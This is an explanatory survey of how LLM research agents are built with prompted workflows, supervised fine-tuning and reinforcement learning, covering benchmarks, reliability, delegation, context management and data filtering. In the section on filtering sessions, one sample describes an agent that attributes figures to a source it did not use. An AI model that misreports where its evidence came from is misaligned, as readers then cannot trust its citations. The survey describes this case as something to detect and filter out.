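# Reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and prompted workflows for building LLM research agents

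## What is a research agent, and what are the three ways to build one?

A research agent is a large language model with search and reading tools that works through several steps before it answers a question. The answer can be a single date or a report of several thousand words with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer report-writing agents under the name "deep research". *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these systems with early retrieval-augmented generation, in which a fixed pipeline fetches some passages and the model answers from them. A research agent instead chooses its next search based on what the last one returned.

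Builders can make a research agent in three ways. In a prompted workflow, they write prompts and code around an existing model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce recorded research sessions. In reinforcement learning (RL), they let the model attempt questions and train it to make its better-scoring attempts more likely. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025) divides the field in the same way. A builder can use all three methods on one agent, and most strong open agents combine them.

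### One question, step by step

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) includes a short session, written by hand, that shows the whole loop. The task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The session uses three Wikipedia tools. Search takes a title and returns the first five sentences of that article, or a list of similar titles if no such article exists. Lookup returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, like Ctrl+F in a browser. Finish ends the session with an answer.

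The agent starts by writing a one-sentence plan to find the orogeny, the area its eastern sector reaches, and that area's elevation. It searches for "Colorado orogeny", but the passage it gets doesn't mention an eastern sector, so it looks up that phrase and finds a sentence that places the sector in the High Plains. It then searches for "High Plains" and learns that the name covers two regions. It picks the American one, searches again to find the elevation, and in the fifth step answers "1,800 to 7,000 ft".

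In a running agent, the model only generates text, which consists of its reasoning and commands. The harness, which is ordinary code, extracts each command from that text, runs the matching tool (to open a web page, for example), appends the result to the session and calls the model again. The harness also stores the prompts, limits the number of steps, and summarises or discards old material when a session exceeds the model's input limit. The full record of an attempt, from the first line of reasoning to the final answer, is called a trajectory.

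In notation, at step $t$ the model receives the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which contains every observation and action so far, and samples its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. Yao and colleagues counted free text as one of the actions. Writing out reasoning doesn't affect the outside world, but it adds to the context and so influences every later action.

Later agents use the same loop with more and better tools. In *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), the agent can take four kinds of action (think, call a tool, cite, answer). Its tools let it search the web, read pages and search scientific papers, with at most ten tool calls per question.

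Giving a model tools changes how it fails but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Yao and colleagues tested their method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. They examined 50 wrong answers from the agent and 50 from the same model reasoning from memory. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of the agent's. But 23% of the agent's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and 47% came from bad reasoning, including loops of repeated thoughts and actions. Overall, the agent scored slightly lower, at 27.4% compared with 29.4% for the model reasoning from memory.

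### What the builder changes

A prompted workflow leaves the model's weights unchanged. Yao and colleagues put six hand-written example sessions into the prompt of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model and found that adding more did not help. A more elaborate workflow might use separate prompts for planning, searching and writing, with code that runs them in a fixed order. In both cases, the builder edits prompts or code, and the changes take effect on the next question.

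With SFT, the builder changes the model's weights by training it on recorded trajectories, which can come from people, a stronger model or the model itself. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each recorded token. Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 agent trajectories that had ended in correct answers. On these models, the search-and-reason format was the worst of four methods when prompted but the best after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion model. A few thousand training examples were enough to teach the small models a procedure they had struggled to learn from a handful of examples in a prompt.

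RL also edits the weights, but the builder supplies no sessions to copy. What RL needs is questions, working tools and a scoring rule. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, write the simplest such rule as

$$R(q, \tau) = g(\hat{y}(\tau),\, y_q^*).$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory for question $q$, $\hat{y}(\tau)$ is its final answer, $y_q^*$ is the known correct answer, and $g$ is a comparison such as exact match. The model generates rollouts (trajectories of its own), and an algorithm updates the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. This algorithm is often GRPO, which scores each rollout relative to others for the same question. Open questions have no $y_q^*$, so a second language model (the judge) scores the report against a weighted list of criteria (the rubric).

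Li and colleagues argue that this difference matters most when something goes wrong. A model trained on recorded sessions learns the format of tool calls and a sensible order of steps, but it never encounters the consequences of its own mistakes during training. In RL, it encounters failed searches and blocked pages itself, and rollouts that recover from them score higher. The argument is plausible and directly relevant to the useless searches and loops that Yao and colleagues counted. However, it comes from a survey devoted to RL and rests on reasoning about mechanisms, so the size of the effect has to be measured experimentally.

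DR Tulu combines the three approaches in one agent. Shao and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They prompted the much stronger GPT-5 to carry out research sessions, kept 16,000 of them after filtering, and fine-tuned the small model on those. Then they ran RL on roughly 9,000 open questions, with rubric scores as the reward. The fine-tuning data therefore came from a prompted workflow, and the finished agent still runs inside a harness with its own prompt.

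### From WebGPT to the open trained agents

Training research agents came before prompting them. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to operate a text-only browser with commands for searching, clicking, scrolling and quoting. They collected about 6,000 human demonstrations for the model to imitate, and about 21,500 judgements of which of two answers was better. They used the judgements to train a reward model, which predicts human preference, and then used its scores as the reward for RL and to pick the best of several finished answers. Compared with a single answer from the imitation-only model, raters preferred the best of 64 answers 68% of the time and the RL model's answer 58% of the time. Adding RL to picking the best brought no significant benefit. The team's strongest system, imitation plus best of 64, beat the human demonstrators' answers 56%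 of the time.

*ReAct* followed in October 2022 and needed only a few hand-written examples, whereas WebGPT had needed thousands. Prompting was still common in 2024. The agents from that year in Huang and colleagues' catalogue all run on general-purpose models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

RL became a main method again in February 2025. OpenAI trained a version of its o3 reasoning model end to end by RL on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, and the resulting agent spends 5 to 30 minutes on a question, according to *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) adds that the tasks ranged from questions with known answers to open-ended ones with rubrics, and that a reasoning model did the grading.

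Open versions appeared within weeks. Search-R1 and R1-Searcher came out in March 2025, DeepResearcher in April, WebDancer in May and WebSailor in July, most of them built on Alibaba's Qwen models. These agents trained on questions with short, checkable answers. Shao and colleagues describe DR Tulu, from November 2025, as the first fully open model trained directly for long reports. By May 2026, the training recipe had gained another stage. The family of open agents in *QUEST* (2026), the largest with 35 billion parameters, goes through mid-training (a further round of broad training before fine-tuning), then SFT, then RL. Commercial models also improved quickly. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, *SearchArt* (2026) lists 54.9% for GPT-5, 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

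### What the benchmarks score

Tests of research agents fall into two families. Short-answer benchmarks have one brief correct answer per question. Long-form benchmarks ask for a report.

| Benchmark | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA and similar multi-hop sets | Combine facts from several Wikipedia passages | Match with a reference answer |
| GAIA | Assistant problems that need browsing, files and several steps, at three levels of difficulty | Share of answers correct |
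| BrowseComp | Find obscure, interlinked facts on the web | Share of answers correct |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Synthesise scientific literature | Rubric, plus finer measures |
| ResearchQA | Synthesise scientific literature | Rubric |
| HealthBench | Answer healthcare questions at length | Rubric, with negative points for harmful content |
| DeepResearch Bench | Write reports on general subjects | Rubric, plus finer measures |

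The finer measures include relevance, obedience to instructions and the quality of citations.

Grading short answers by exact match is crude. In the sample that Yao and colleagues read, 29% of the agent's "failures" were correct answers worded differently from the reference. BrowseComp avoids this by using a language model as the grader (*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, 2026). Testing on the live web causes other problems. OpenAI found GAIA's answers widely leaked online and had to block several sites during its test. Search results also change over time, which makes two runs hard to compare. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this by replacing live search with a fixed collection of documents (*CAFE*, 2026).

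A good score in one family is weak evidence of a good score in the other. Shao and colleagues ran Search-R1, an agent trained on short answers, on the four long-form benchmarks, and it averaged 14.9. Plain Qwen3-8B, with a simple retrieval step and no research training, averaged 36.5. The comparison is a little unfair because Search-R1 uses an older base model and produces no citations, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

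### Five measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) criticizes agent benchmarks for typically reporting one accuracy figure from one run. Correctness is the first thing to measure in a research agent, and the simple reward $R(q, \tau)$ above depends on nothing else. Someone who relies on the agent needs four more measures.

Citations should support the claims they accompany. Shao and colleagues measure this as the proportion of cited claims that the cited source's text fully supports. Good citation support does not guarantee correctness. On their 47 expert-written questions about genetic diseases, agents built on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the expected facts than DR Tulu did, but DR Tulu stayed competitive on citation support.

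An agent should also abstain, or decline to answer, when the evidence is missing. Abstention should be measured alongside how often the agent gives a useful answer, because an agent that always declines is never wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, Nakano and colleagues report that 75% of WebGPT's answers were true but only 54% were both true and informative. Direct measurements of abstention in search agents are scarce. In a test of social stereotypes, OpenAI reports that its deep research model was correct on 63% of ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown", and on 95% of questions with a clear answer. Because that test is about bias, it is only weak evidence of what the agent does when the web holds no answer. Good abstention also depends on the agent being less confident when it is wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues found no noticeable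 improvement in this on GAIA in recent models.

Consistency concerns repeated runs of the same task, and there are two standard ways to score them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. All-runs success, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced as pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.6 on each independent run, the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds is $1 - 0.4^4 \approx 0.97$, while the chance that all four succeed is $0.6^4 \approx 0.13$.

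A second agent might always solve the same 60% of its tasks and never solve the rest. Its single-run score, pass@4 and all-four success rate would all be 60%. The two agents have the same single-run score but need to be used very differently. A user can learn which tasks to give the second agent, whereas any answer from the first could be wrong.

Real agents lie in between. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested each model 20 times on each of 507 business-software tasks, which are not research tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single runs and solved 46.89% of the tasks all 20 times, so most of its successes came from tasks it solved every time. If each run had had an independent 58% chance of success, Astra would have solved only about 0.002% of the tasks all 20 times.

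Which count matters depends on whether anyone can recognise a success. Programmers can run tests on code, so one good attempt in four is useful. Someone who asks a research question usually doesn't know the answer and can't tell which run is good. Voting across runs helps somewhat when answers are short. OpenAI's agent scored 67.36% on GAIA with single runs and 72.57% with a consensus of 64 runs.

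Reports offer nothing so simple to vote on, and they vary a great deal. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two together. The median was 0.12 for named entities, such as organisations and products, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. The median report cited 79 addresses, so two reports would typically share only one or two, and a reader who checked the sources of one would have checked almost none of the other's. This was one prompt to one system, and the low overlap doesn't show that the reports were wrong, because different pages can support the same claim.

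The last measure is stability when tools or tasks change. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1, so a fall from 60% to 48% gives 0.8. They tested 15 models on GAIA and on τ-bench's simulated customer service. They made tools fail with 20% probability, altered the names and formats in the tool interfaces, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models handled the failures and altered formats well. Rewording reduced accuracy more, by amounts that varied widely between models. All these changes are milder than a new search engine or an unfamiliar subject, which the study did not test.

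## How far does a prompted workflow get without any training?

A builder who doesn't train the model still has to decide how much of the research the code controls and how much the model does. This decision can change an agent's score by 20 points or more, and the best split for one kind of task can work poorly for another.

### Pipelines, loops and lead agents

In a fixed pipeline, code sets the order of the steps. The shortest pipeline is simple retrieval, with one search followed by one answer. In a longer one, the code first prompts the model for a plan, which is a list of sub-questions or section headings. It sends each item to a search engine and keeps the best passages. It then calls the model once per section to write a draft, with that section's passages in the prompt. A final call matches claims to passages and inserts the citations. The builder knows roughly how many calls a question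 will take and can test each stage separately. But if a passage shows that the plan was wrong, the pipeline has no step for changing it.

In a free loop, such as ReAct, the model chooses every action, including when to stop. It can change course after reading a surprising page, but it can also give up after one search or repeat the same search ten times.

In a third design, a lead agent directs other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the version used in its Claude Research product. The lead agent analyses the question, chooses a strategy and starts several sub-agents, which search in parallel. Each sub-agent runs its own loop in its own context and returns its findings, so the lead agent doesn't have to keep every page they read in its own context. A memory module stores intermediate material, and a separate citation agent handles the references.

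### The same model in different workflows

Shao and colleagues' evaluation of DR Tulu also covers prompted workflows, several of which use the same model in two arrangements. Of the models in these workflows, only WebThinker-32B-DPO has had research training. Its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse outputs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

| Model and workflow | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
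|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, simple retrieval | 40.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, free loop | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| QwQ-32B, simple retrieval | 41.9 | 24.5 | 60.9 | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| QwQ-32B, WebThinker report pipeline | 45.2 | 36.5 | 72.8 | 37.9 | 48.1 |
| WebThinker-32B-DPO, default mode | 32.9 | 11.1 | 48.6 | 23.3 | 28.9 |
| WebThinker-32B-DPO, report pipeline | 46.7 | 39.4 | 74.2 | 40.6 | 50.2 |
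| Claude Sonnet, Ai2 ScholarQA pipeline | 87.7 | 32.0 | 75.0 | 36.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5, DR Tulu's search tools | 61.1 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 50.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5, another search setup | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |

Letting Qwen3-8B control its own searches lowered its average score on long-form benchmarks from 36.5 to 31.9. Its score fell on three of them but rose 17 points on ScholarQA-CS2, possibly because citations also count toward that score and the model is prompted to include them. On three sets of short-answer factual questions, the model averaged 26.8 with simple retrieval and 47.5 when it controlled its searches. So without further training, an 8-billion-parameter model can find facts by searching freely, but it struggles to turn them into a report.

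The WebThinker report pipeline raised WebThinker-32B-DPO's score from 28.9 to 50.2. Plain QwQ-32B, without the preference training, scored 48.1 in the same pipeline, about two points lower.

A pipeline can also work well only on the kind of task it was built for. Ai2 ScholarQA, built to synthesise scientific literature, scores 87.7 on that task, almost as high as the trained DR Tulu. On DeepResearch Bench, which covers general subjects, it scores 36.1, lower than QwQ-32B with simple retrieval.

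The two GPT-5 rows are 14.5 points apart on average but almost equal on DeepResearch Bench. We can't attribute the whole gap to the harness, because Shao and colleagues reused leaderboard scores for most closed systems, and the higher GPT-5 row relies on samples of 100 questions for HealthBench and ResearchQA. Other rows in the table differ in search engine, prompts and number of tool calls, as well as in what controls the steps. The existing open agents also produce no citations, so they score zero on that part of ScholarQA-CS2. These problems probably don't fully explain large differences within one model, such as WebThinker's 21 points, but they may explain differences of two or three points.

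### Does delegation help?

In Anthropic's internal tests, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* (2025). This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 45% to 86%. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, cites Anthropic's estimate that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. A single research agent also uses far more tokens than a chat, so delegation accounts for only part of that multiple.

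Other tests have found much smaller gains. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs in the same harness, with a limit of four agents. On Deep Research Bench II, which scores reports by the share of rubric items they satisfy, the single agent scored 51.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The multi-agent designs scored between 48.4% and 55.2%, and the best of them was the team's own. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the single agent scored 52.8% and the others between 50.9% and 55.7%. The effect of delegation on input tokens ranged from a 4% decrease to a 39% increase, while output tokens roughly tripled.

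On two coding benchmarks, the three designs that Yuan and colleagues took from earlier work always did worse than the single agent. Their explanation is that delegation suits work that splits into largely separate parts. Two sub-questions of a report may have little to do with each other, whereas one decision in a program can affect all the later ones.

Part of the discrepancy with Anthropic's result may come from the models. Anthropic tested a 2025 model, and a stronger single agent leaves less for sub-agents to add. Context limits also matter. In simulations in *OrchBench* (2026), the quality advantage of multi-agent plans shrank from 0.302 to 0.007 as the context limit grew from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Once everything fitted into one context, passing information between agents mostly just lost some of it.

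A multi-agent system also usually uses more tokens than a single agent, so it might perform better simply because it does more reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both designs the same number of reasoning tokens. Across three model families, single agents matched or beat the multi-agent systems.

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) suggests the opposite, at least for agents that analyse data. When GPT-5.5 worked alone, it tended to answer before looking anything up. When the experimenters rejected its early answers to make it use a larger budget, it ran about one action per attempt and then repeated an answer until the budget ran out. On one benchmark, 5% of these forced runs used the web, compared with 98% of runs in which a planner asked specialist agents for specific evidence. Delegation imposes a procedure that such a model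 doesn't follow unaided, whereas a larger budget alone doesn't help it.

### Making room in a long session

Sub-agents keep the lead agent's context free of most of what they read. A harness can also save context for a single agent by deleting or summarising old material, which is called context management. The simplest version, "discard-all", comes from DeepSeek-V3.2. In the setup that *Jais 3* (2026) describes, the harness removes all earlier tool calls and their results when the context reaches 95,000 tokens, and the model then continues.

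Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Iris*, measured how much this helps two search agents they had trained, Iris-mini (35 billion parameters) and Iris-pro (397 billion). In their version of discard-all, the agent restarts the question when the context reaches a threshold. They also tried "retry", in which the harness summarises a failed attempt and adds the summary to the question before the next attempt. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, DeepSearchQA rewards complete answers, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert academic questions.

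| Agent | Context management | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | DeepSearchQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris-mini | None | 64.7 | 72.3 | 81.0 | 43.2 |
| Iris-mini | Discard-all | 82.2 | 84.8 | 86.9 | 52.3 |
| Iris-mini | Discard-all and retry | 85.9 | 85.1 | 89.9 | 52.4 |
| Iris-pro | None | 72.6 | 76.8 | 86.4 | 50.8 |
| Iris-pro | Discard-all | 88.6 | 85.1 | 92.9 | 56.4 |
| Iris-pro | Discard-all and retry | 90.3 | 85.1 | 93.4 | 56.6 |

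Liu and colleagues say that context management improves scores on these benchmarks by more than most reported differences between systems, and their results support this. Discard-all adds 17.5 points to Iris-mini's score on BrowseComp, compared with its 3.4-point lead over the next-best agent of its size. With discard-all, Iris-mini also beats the large model run without context management, which has eleven times as many parameters.

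The gain depends on how often sessions run out of context. It is largest on BrowseComp, whose questions need long searches. Humanity's Last Exam depends more on knowledge and reasoning, and Iris-mini gains about half as much on it, despite starting from a much lower score than on BrowseComp. The smaller model generally gains more because it takes more steps to answer the same question, so it fills its context sooner.

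*CORE* (2026) also tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent with 30 billion parameters, on BrowseComp-Plus. Without search, the agent answered 4.58% of questions correctly. Basic retrieval raised this to about 62.6%, better passage ranking to 70.84%, and the addition of context management to 80.12%.

These gains take extra computing, because each reset lets the agent search more on the same question and a retry can mean another full attempt. Liu and colleagues kept the tools, context limit and maximum number of turns the same, but not the total computing used. The benchmarks also reward short or list-like answers. Discarding everything would probably do more harm to an agent that has to cite forty sources in a report, but neither team tested that. The immediate problem in comparing published scores is that harnesses differ. *Jais 3* includes a warning that its own BrowseComp scores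 are not strictly comparable for this reason.

### Letting a model rewrite the prompts

Builders usually improve prompts by reading failed runs and editing the instructions. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates this. It starts by running a workflow with minimal prompts on a few training questions. A language model then reads the transcripts, scores and any written feedback, and rewrites the prompt for one step of the workflow. If the new prompt does better on the same questions, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool. It chooses the next prompt to revise from those that score highest on at least one validation question, so a prompt with an unusual strength can be chosen even if its average score is mediocre.

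One workflow tested with GEPA answers HotpotQA questions by searching twice. The original prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version is a page long and includes instructions to look for what the first search missed and not to paraphrase the question. It also includes an example in which the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

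On the two multi-hop retrieval tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by a wide margin. Both methods started from Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Starting workflow | After GRPO | After GEPA | GRPO rollouts | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 24,000 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence to check claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 24,000 | 7,051 |

Agrawal and colleagues report "up to 35 times" fewer rollouts across their six tasks. On these two tasks, it was about 3.5 times fewer. GRPO scored higher on a set of competition mathematics problems, 38.0 to 32.0.

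The main weakness of the comparison is the GRPO run, which improved the HotpotQA score by only one point and so is little evidence of what a well-tuned run could achieve. In the main experiment, it trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), although full fine-tuning gave a similar result. GEPA also had more information to learn from, since it used written feedback while GRPO used only a score. The workflows are short, with a fixed number of searches, so the result may not extend to an agent that browses for an hour.

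*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, October 2026), a replication using DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, found no gain from GEPA on HotpotQA. DeepSeek's score fell by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points, and for Qwen, GEPA returned the original one-line prompt. On mathematics problems, GEPA raised accuracy by 5.6 and 7.6 points. But this version of HotpotQA gives the model ten paragraphs that already include the two it needs, so there was no search query to improve. In the original study, GEPA's most elaborate instructions were about search queries. The newer models also started above 81 on the main measure, which left less room for improvement. The replication had no GRPO run, so it did not test the part of the original claim that concerns GRPO.

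Giummarra and colleagues also explain how an optimiser can fool its user. If it tries $k$ candidate prompts on the same $n$ validation questions and keeps the best, the winner will look better than the original even when no candidate is. The expected size of this illusory gain is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

where $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the two prompts' scores. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with $n = 100$, $k = 9$ and $\sigma_\Delta = 0.181$, this comes to 3.8 points. The gain that GEPA actually recorded in validation was 1.3. Another optimiser in the study, SkillOpt, gained 15.6 points in validation with Qwen and then lost 3.2 on new questions. Builders who tune prompts by hand on a few dozen examples run the same risk.

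It is unclear how well prompts optimised for one model work on another. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3-8B, and its HotpotQA score rose from 38.0 to 65.7. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts that GEPA had developed on DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than hand-written ones in both tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in one of two on GLM 5. A team that switches models should expect to at least retest its prompts.

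### Where prompted workflows fail

Prompts and code can't fully compensate for a model that searches badly. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, with MiroThinker-30B, an open model for research tasks. Both ran in the same harness with the same two tools, search and fetch. A judge read about 100 trajectories per model on each benchmark and labelled the errors.

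| Benchmark | GPT-5-mini: runs that stopped too early | MiroThinker: runs that stopped too early | GPT-5-mini: accuracy | MiroThinker: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 20 | 4 | 15% | 17% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 38 | 1 | 29% | 42% |
| GAIA | 41 | 12 | 56% | 63% |
| XBench-DS | 75 | 1 | 41% | 73% |

GPT-5-mini, the general-purpose model, failed mainly by giving up. MiroThinker kept going, but on BrowseComp it wrote ineffective queries in 47 runs, compared with 41 for GPT-5-mini, and more often overlooked evidence it had already retrieved. The models differ in much besides research training, so the table can't isolate the effect of that training. It does show that two agents with identical prompts and tools can need quite different fixes.

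In multi-agent systems, performance depends mainly on the lead agent, because larger sub-agents can't make up for a poor plan. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter lead agent, with reasoning switched on, alongside sub-agents of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The system scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 on GAIA, respectively.

Mistakes also pass from one stage to the next. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) traced each failed run of a free-loop agent to the earliest point from which it could not recover. About 78% of failures on BrowseComp began with a bad choice of search direction, compared with about 6% on GAIA, where more of the failures began when the agent put its answer together. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (2026) attributes low scores on its tasks mainly to early retrieval failures that carry through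 later steps.

Simple tool errors are less dangerous. On GAIA, the judge found a fault in 72% of MiroThinker's steps, most often the wrong tool for the purpose, yet the agent still answered 63% of the questions correctly. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise found that retrieval steps were relatively low-risk and that error rates were much higher where the agent made decisions or finalised its answer. Missed checks were less common than other faults but more likely to accompany a failed run. These findings favour putting a verification step before the answer and count against rigid pipelines, which can't search again unless the builder has provided for it.

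Long reports also have other kinds of errors. Yu and colleagues examined 100 reports from each of two workflows on DeepResearch Bench. With GPT-5 in the Open Deep Research framework, 51 reports drifted from the user's request and 25 contained claims that the retrieved sources didn't support. With Step-3.5-Flash in the Step Deep Research framework, only 7 drifted, but 80 contained unsupported claims. Both the model and the framework changed, so we can't tell which caused the difference. GPT-5 was also the judge, which may have biased the results in favour of its own reports. Some errors start before any search. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), misunderstood requirements account for 10.55% of the errors in its taxonomy and rigid planning for 5.60%.

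Pipelines built to write reports also have trouble with easy questions. Shao and colleagues found that fixed-pipeline systems often applied report-style reasoning to simple factual queries. A builder can add a step that sorts questions by type, but then a misclassified question goes through the wrong workflow.

Each extra stage, retry or sub-agent makes a question more expensive to answer. WebThinker's report pipeline costs five times as much per query as its default mode, and the Ai2 ScholarQA pipeline costs about $1.30 per query because it runs on Claude Sonnet. A better prompt can also raise the cost if it is long. In the replication by Giummarra and colleagues, GEPA's prompt for mathematics problems made Qwen's answers shorter and faster, but the prompt was so long that total token use rose by 63%.

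## What does fine-tuning on recorded research sessions teach?

A model that gives up early or writes poor search queries may keep doing so no matter how carefully the builder words the prompt. SFT is meant to change such habits directly, usually by training the model (the student) on recorded research sessions from a stronger model (the teacher).

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, used only recorded sessions. They trained Qwen3-8B first on 33,000 teacher sessions and then on 21,000 pairs of better and worse sessions. The model ran no searches during training, so they used no online RL. They conclude that online RL "is not all you need" for a strong research agent.

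### Writing the questions

A good training question takes many searches to answer but has one answer that a judge can check. Zhou and colleagues automated the writing of such questions. A language model lists ordinary nouns, a search engine finds pages about each, and the model picks out obscure names from those pages. A search agent then explores from each name, recording its properties and its links to other names. From this network, DeepSeek-V3.1 writes a question with one of the names as the answer, and a last pass removes clues that are too specific. This produced 66,000 questions, which took an average of 11.2 tool calls each.

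One question is about a recipe in a role-playing game about space travel. It starts with a material that mummy-like enemies drop in the sequel to an open-world game, then moves on to an achievement in the role-playing game. The question doesn't include either game's title, so the agent has to identify both games before it can look anything up.

Vague clues can also make a question ambiguous or impossible. *Iris* and *OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) both screen questions with two tests. A strong model must first fail the question without tools, which rules out questions it can answer from memory. The same model must then succeed when given the relevant evidence, which rules out most questions with a wrong or unclear answer.

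### Recording and filtering the sessions

The teacher attempts each question with live search tools, often several times. In *QUEST*, the teacher, Tongyi DeepResearch, makes five attempts at each question. When an attempt fails on a question with a checkable answer, the teacher gets three more tries, with the grader's detailed results in the prompt as a hint. The best teacher can depend on the task. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V3.2 for short-answer questions and GPT-5 for reports, because GPT-5 is better at long-form synthesis.

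Zhou and colleagues then run five checks in order and discard a session at its first failure:

1. No tool call returned an error or an empty result.
2. The reasoning and tool calls follow the required format.
3. The session is between 8,192 and 131,072 tokens long. Shorter ones usually come from easy questions.
4. A judge finds that the final answer matches the reference answer.
5. A judge finds no invented search results, faulty logic or wrong assumptions that the agent kept despite contrary evidence.

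The fifth check is needed because an agent can reach a correct answer through faulty steps. In a sample session from Zhou and colleagues, the agent must compare the weights of honey and mayonnaise, using densities from a specified LibreTexts chemistry book. The agent takes the densities from another site but attributes them to the book. Its answer, six cups, is correct, so a check on the answer alone would pass the session.

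Builders also filter sessions by length. *Search More, Think Less* keeps only the shortest correct session for each question. *OpenSeeker-v2* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) discards every session with too few tool calls, and the ones it keeps average 64.67 steps. The first rule removes wasted steps within a question and the second removes easy questions, so the two are compatible. OpenSeeker-v2 scored 46.0% on BrowseComp, compared with 29.5% for the first OpenSeeker. It also used larger networks of pages and more tools, so we can't tell how much the length filter contributed.

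Removing failed sessions from the training data may make little difference. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a student model trained on all 691 recorded sessions scored 43.0% on spreadsheet tasks, and one trained only on the successful sessions scored 44.0%. This result may not carry over to web research, a very different task in which one mistake can waste dozens of steps.

### What the student learns to predict

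Let $c_t$ be the context before step $t$, and let $a_t$ be everything the teacher wrote at that step: its reasoning and a tool call or, at the last step, the answer. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the filtered set of sessions, $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, and $m_t$ is normally 1. The log-probability of $a_t$ is the sum over its tokens. A recorded token to which the student gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.99 adds only 0.01. Training therefore changes the weights most where the student would have done something different from the teacher.

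Tool results are part of the context $c_t$, but they don't count toward the loss because the search engine supplies them when the agent is in use, so the student never needs to write them. If they counted, much of the training would go into predicting the text of web pages, and the student might learn to invent search results. The formula in *OffSeeker* does sum over the whole session, including tool results, although the training code may still leave them out.

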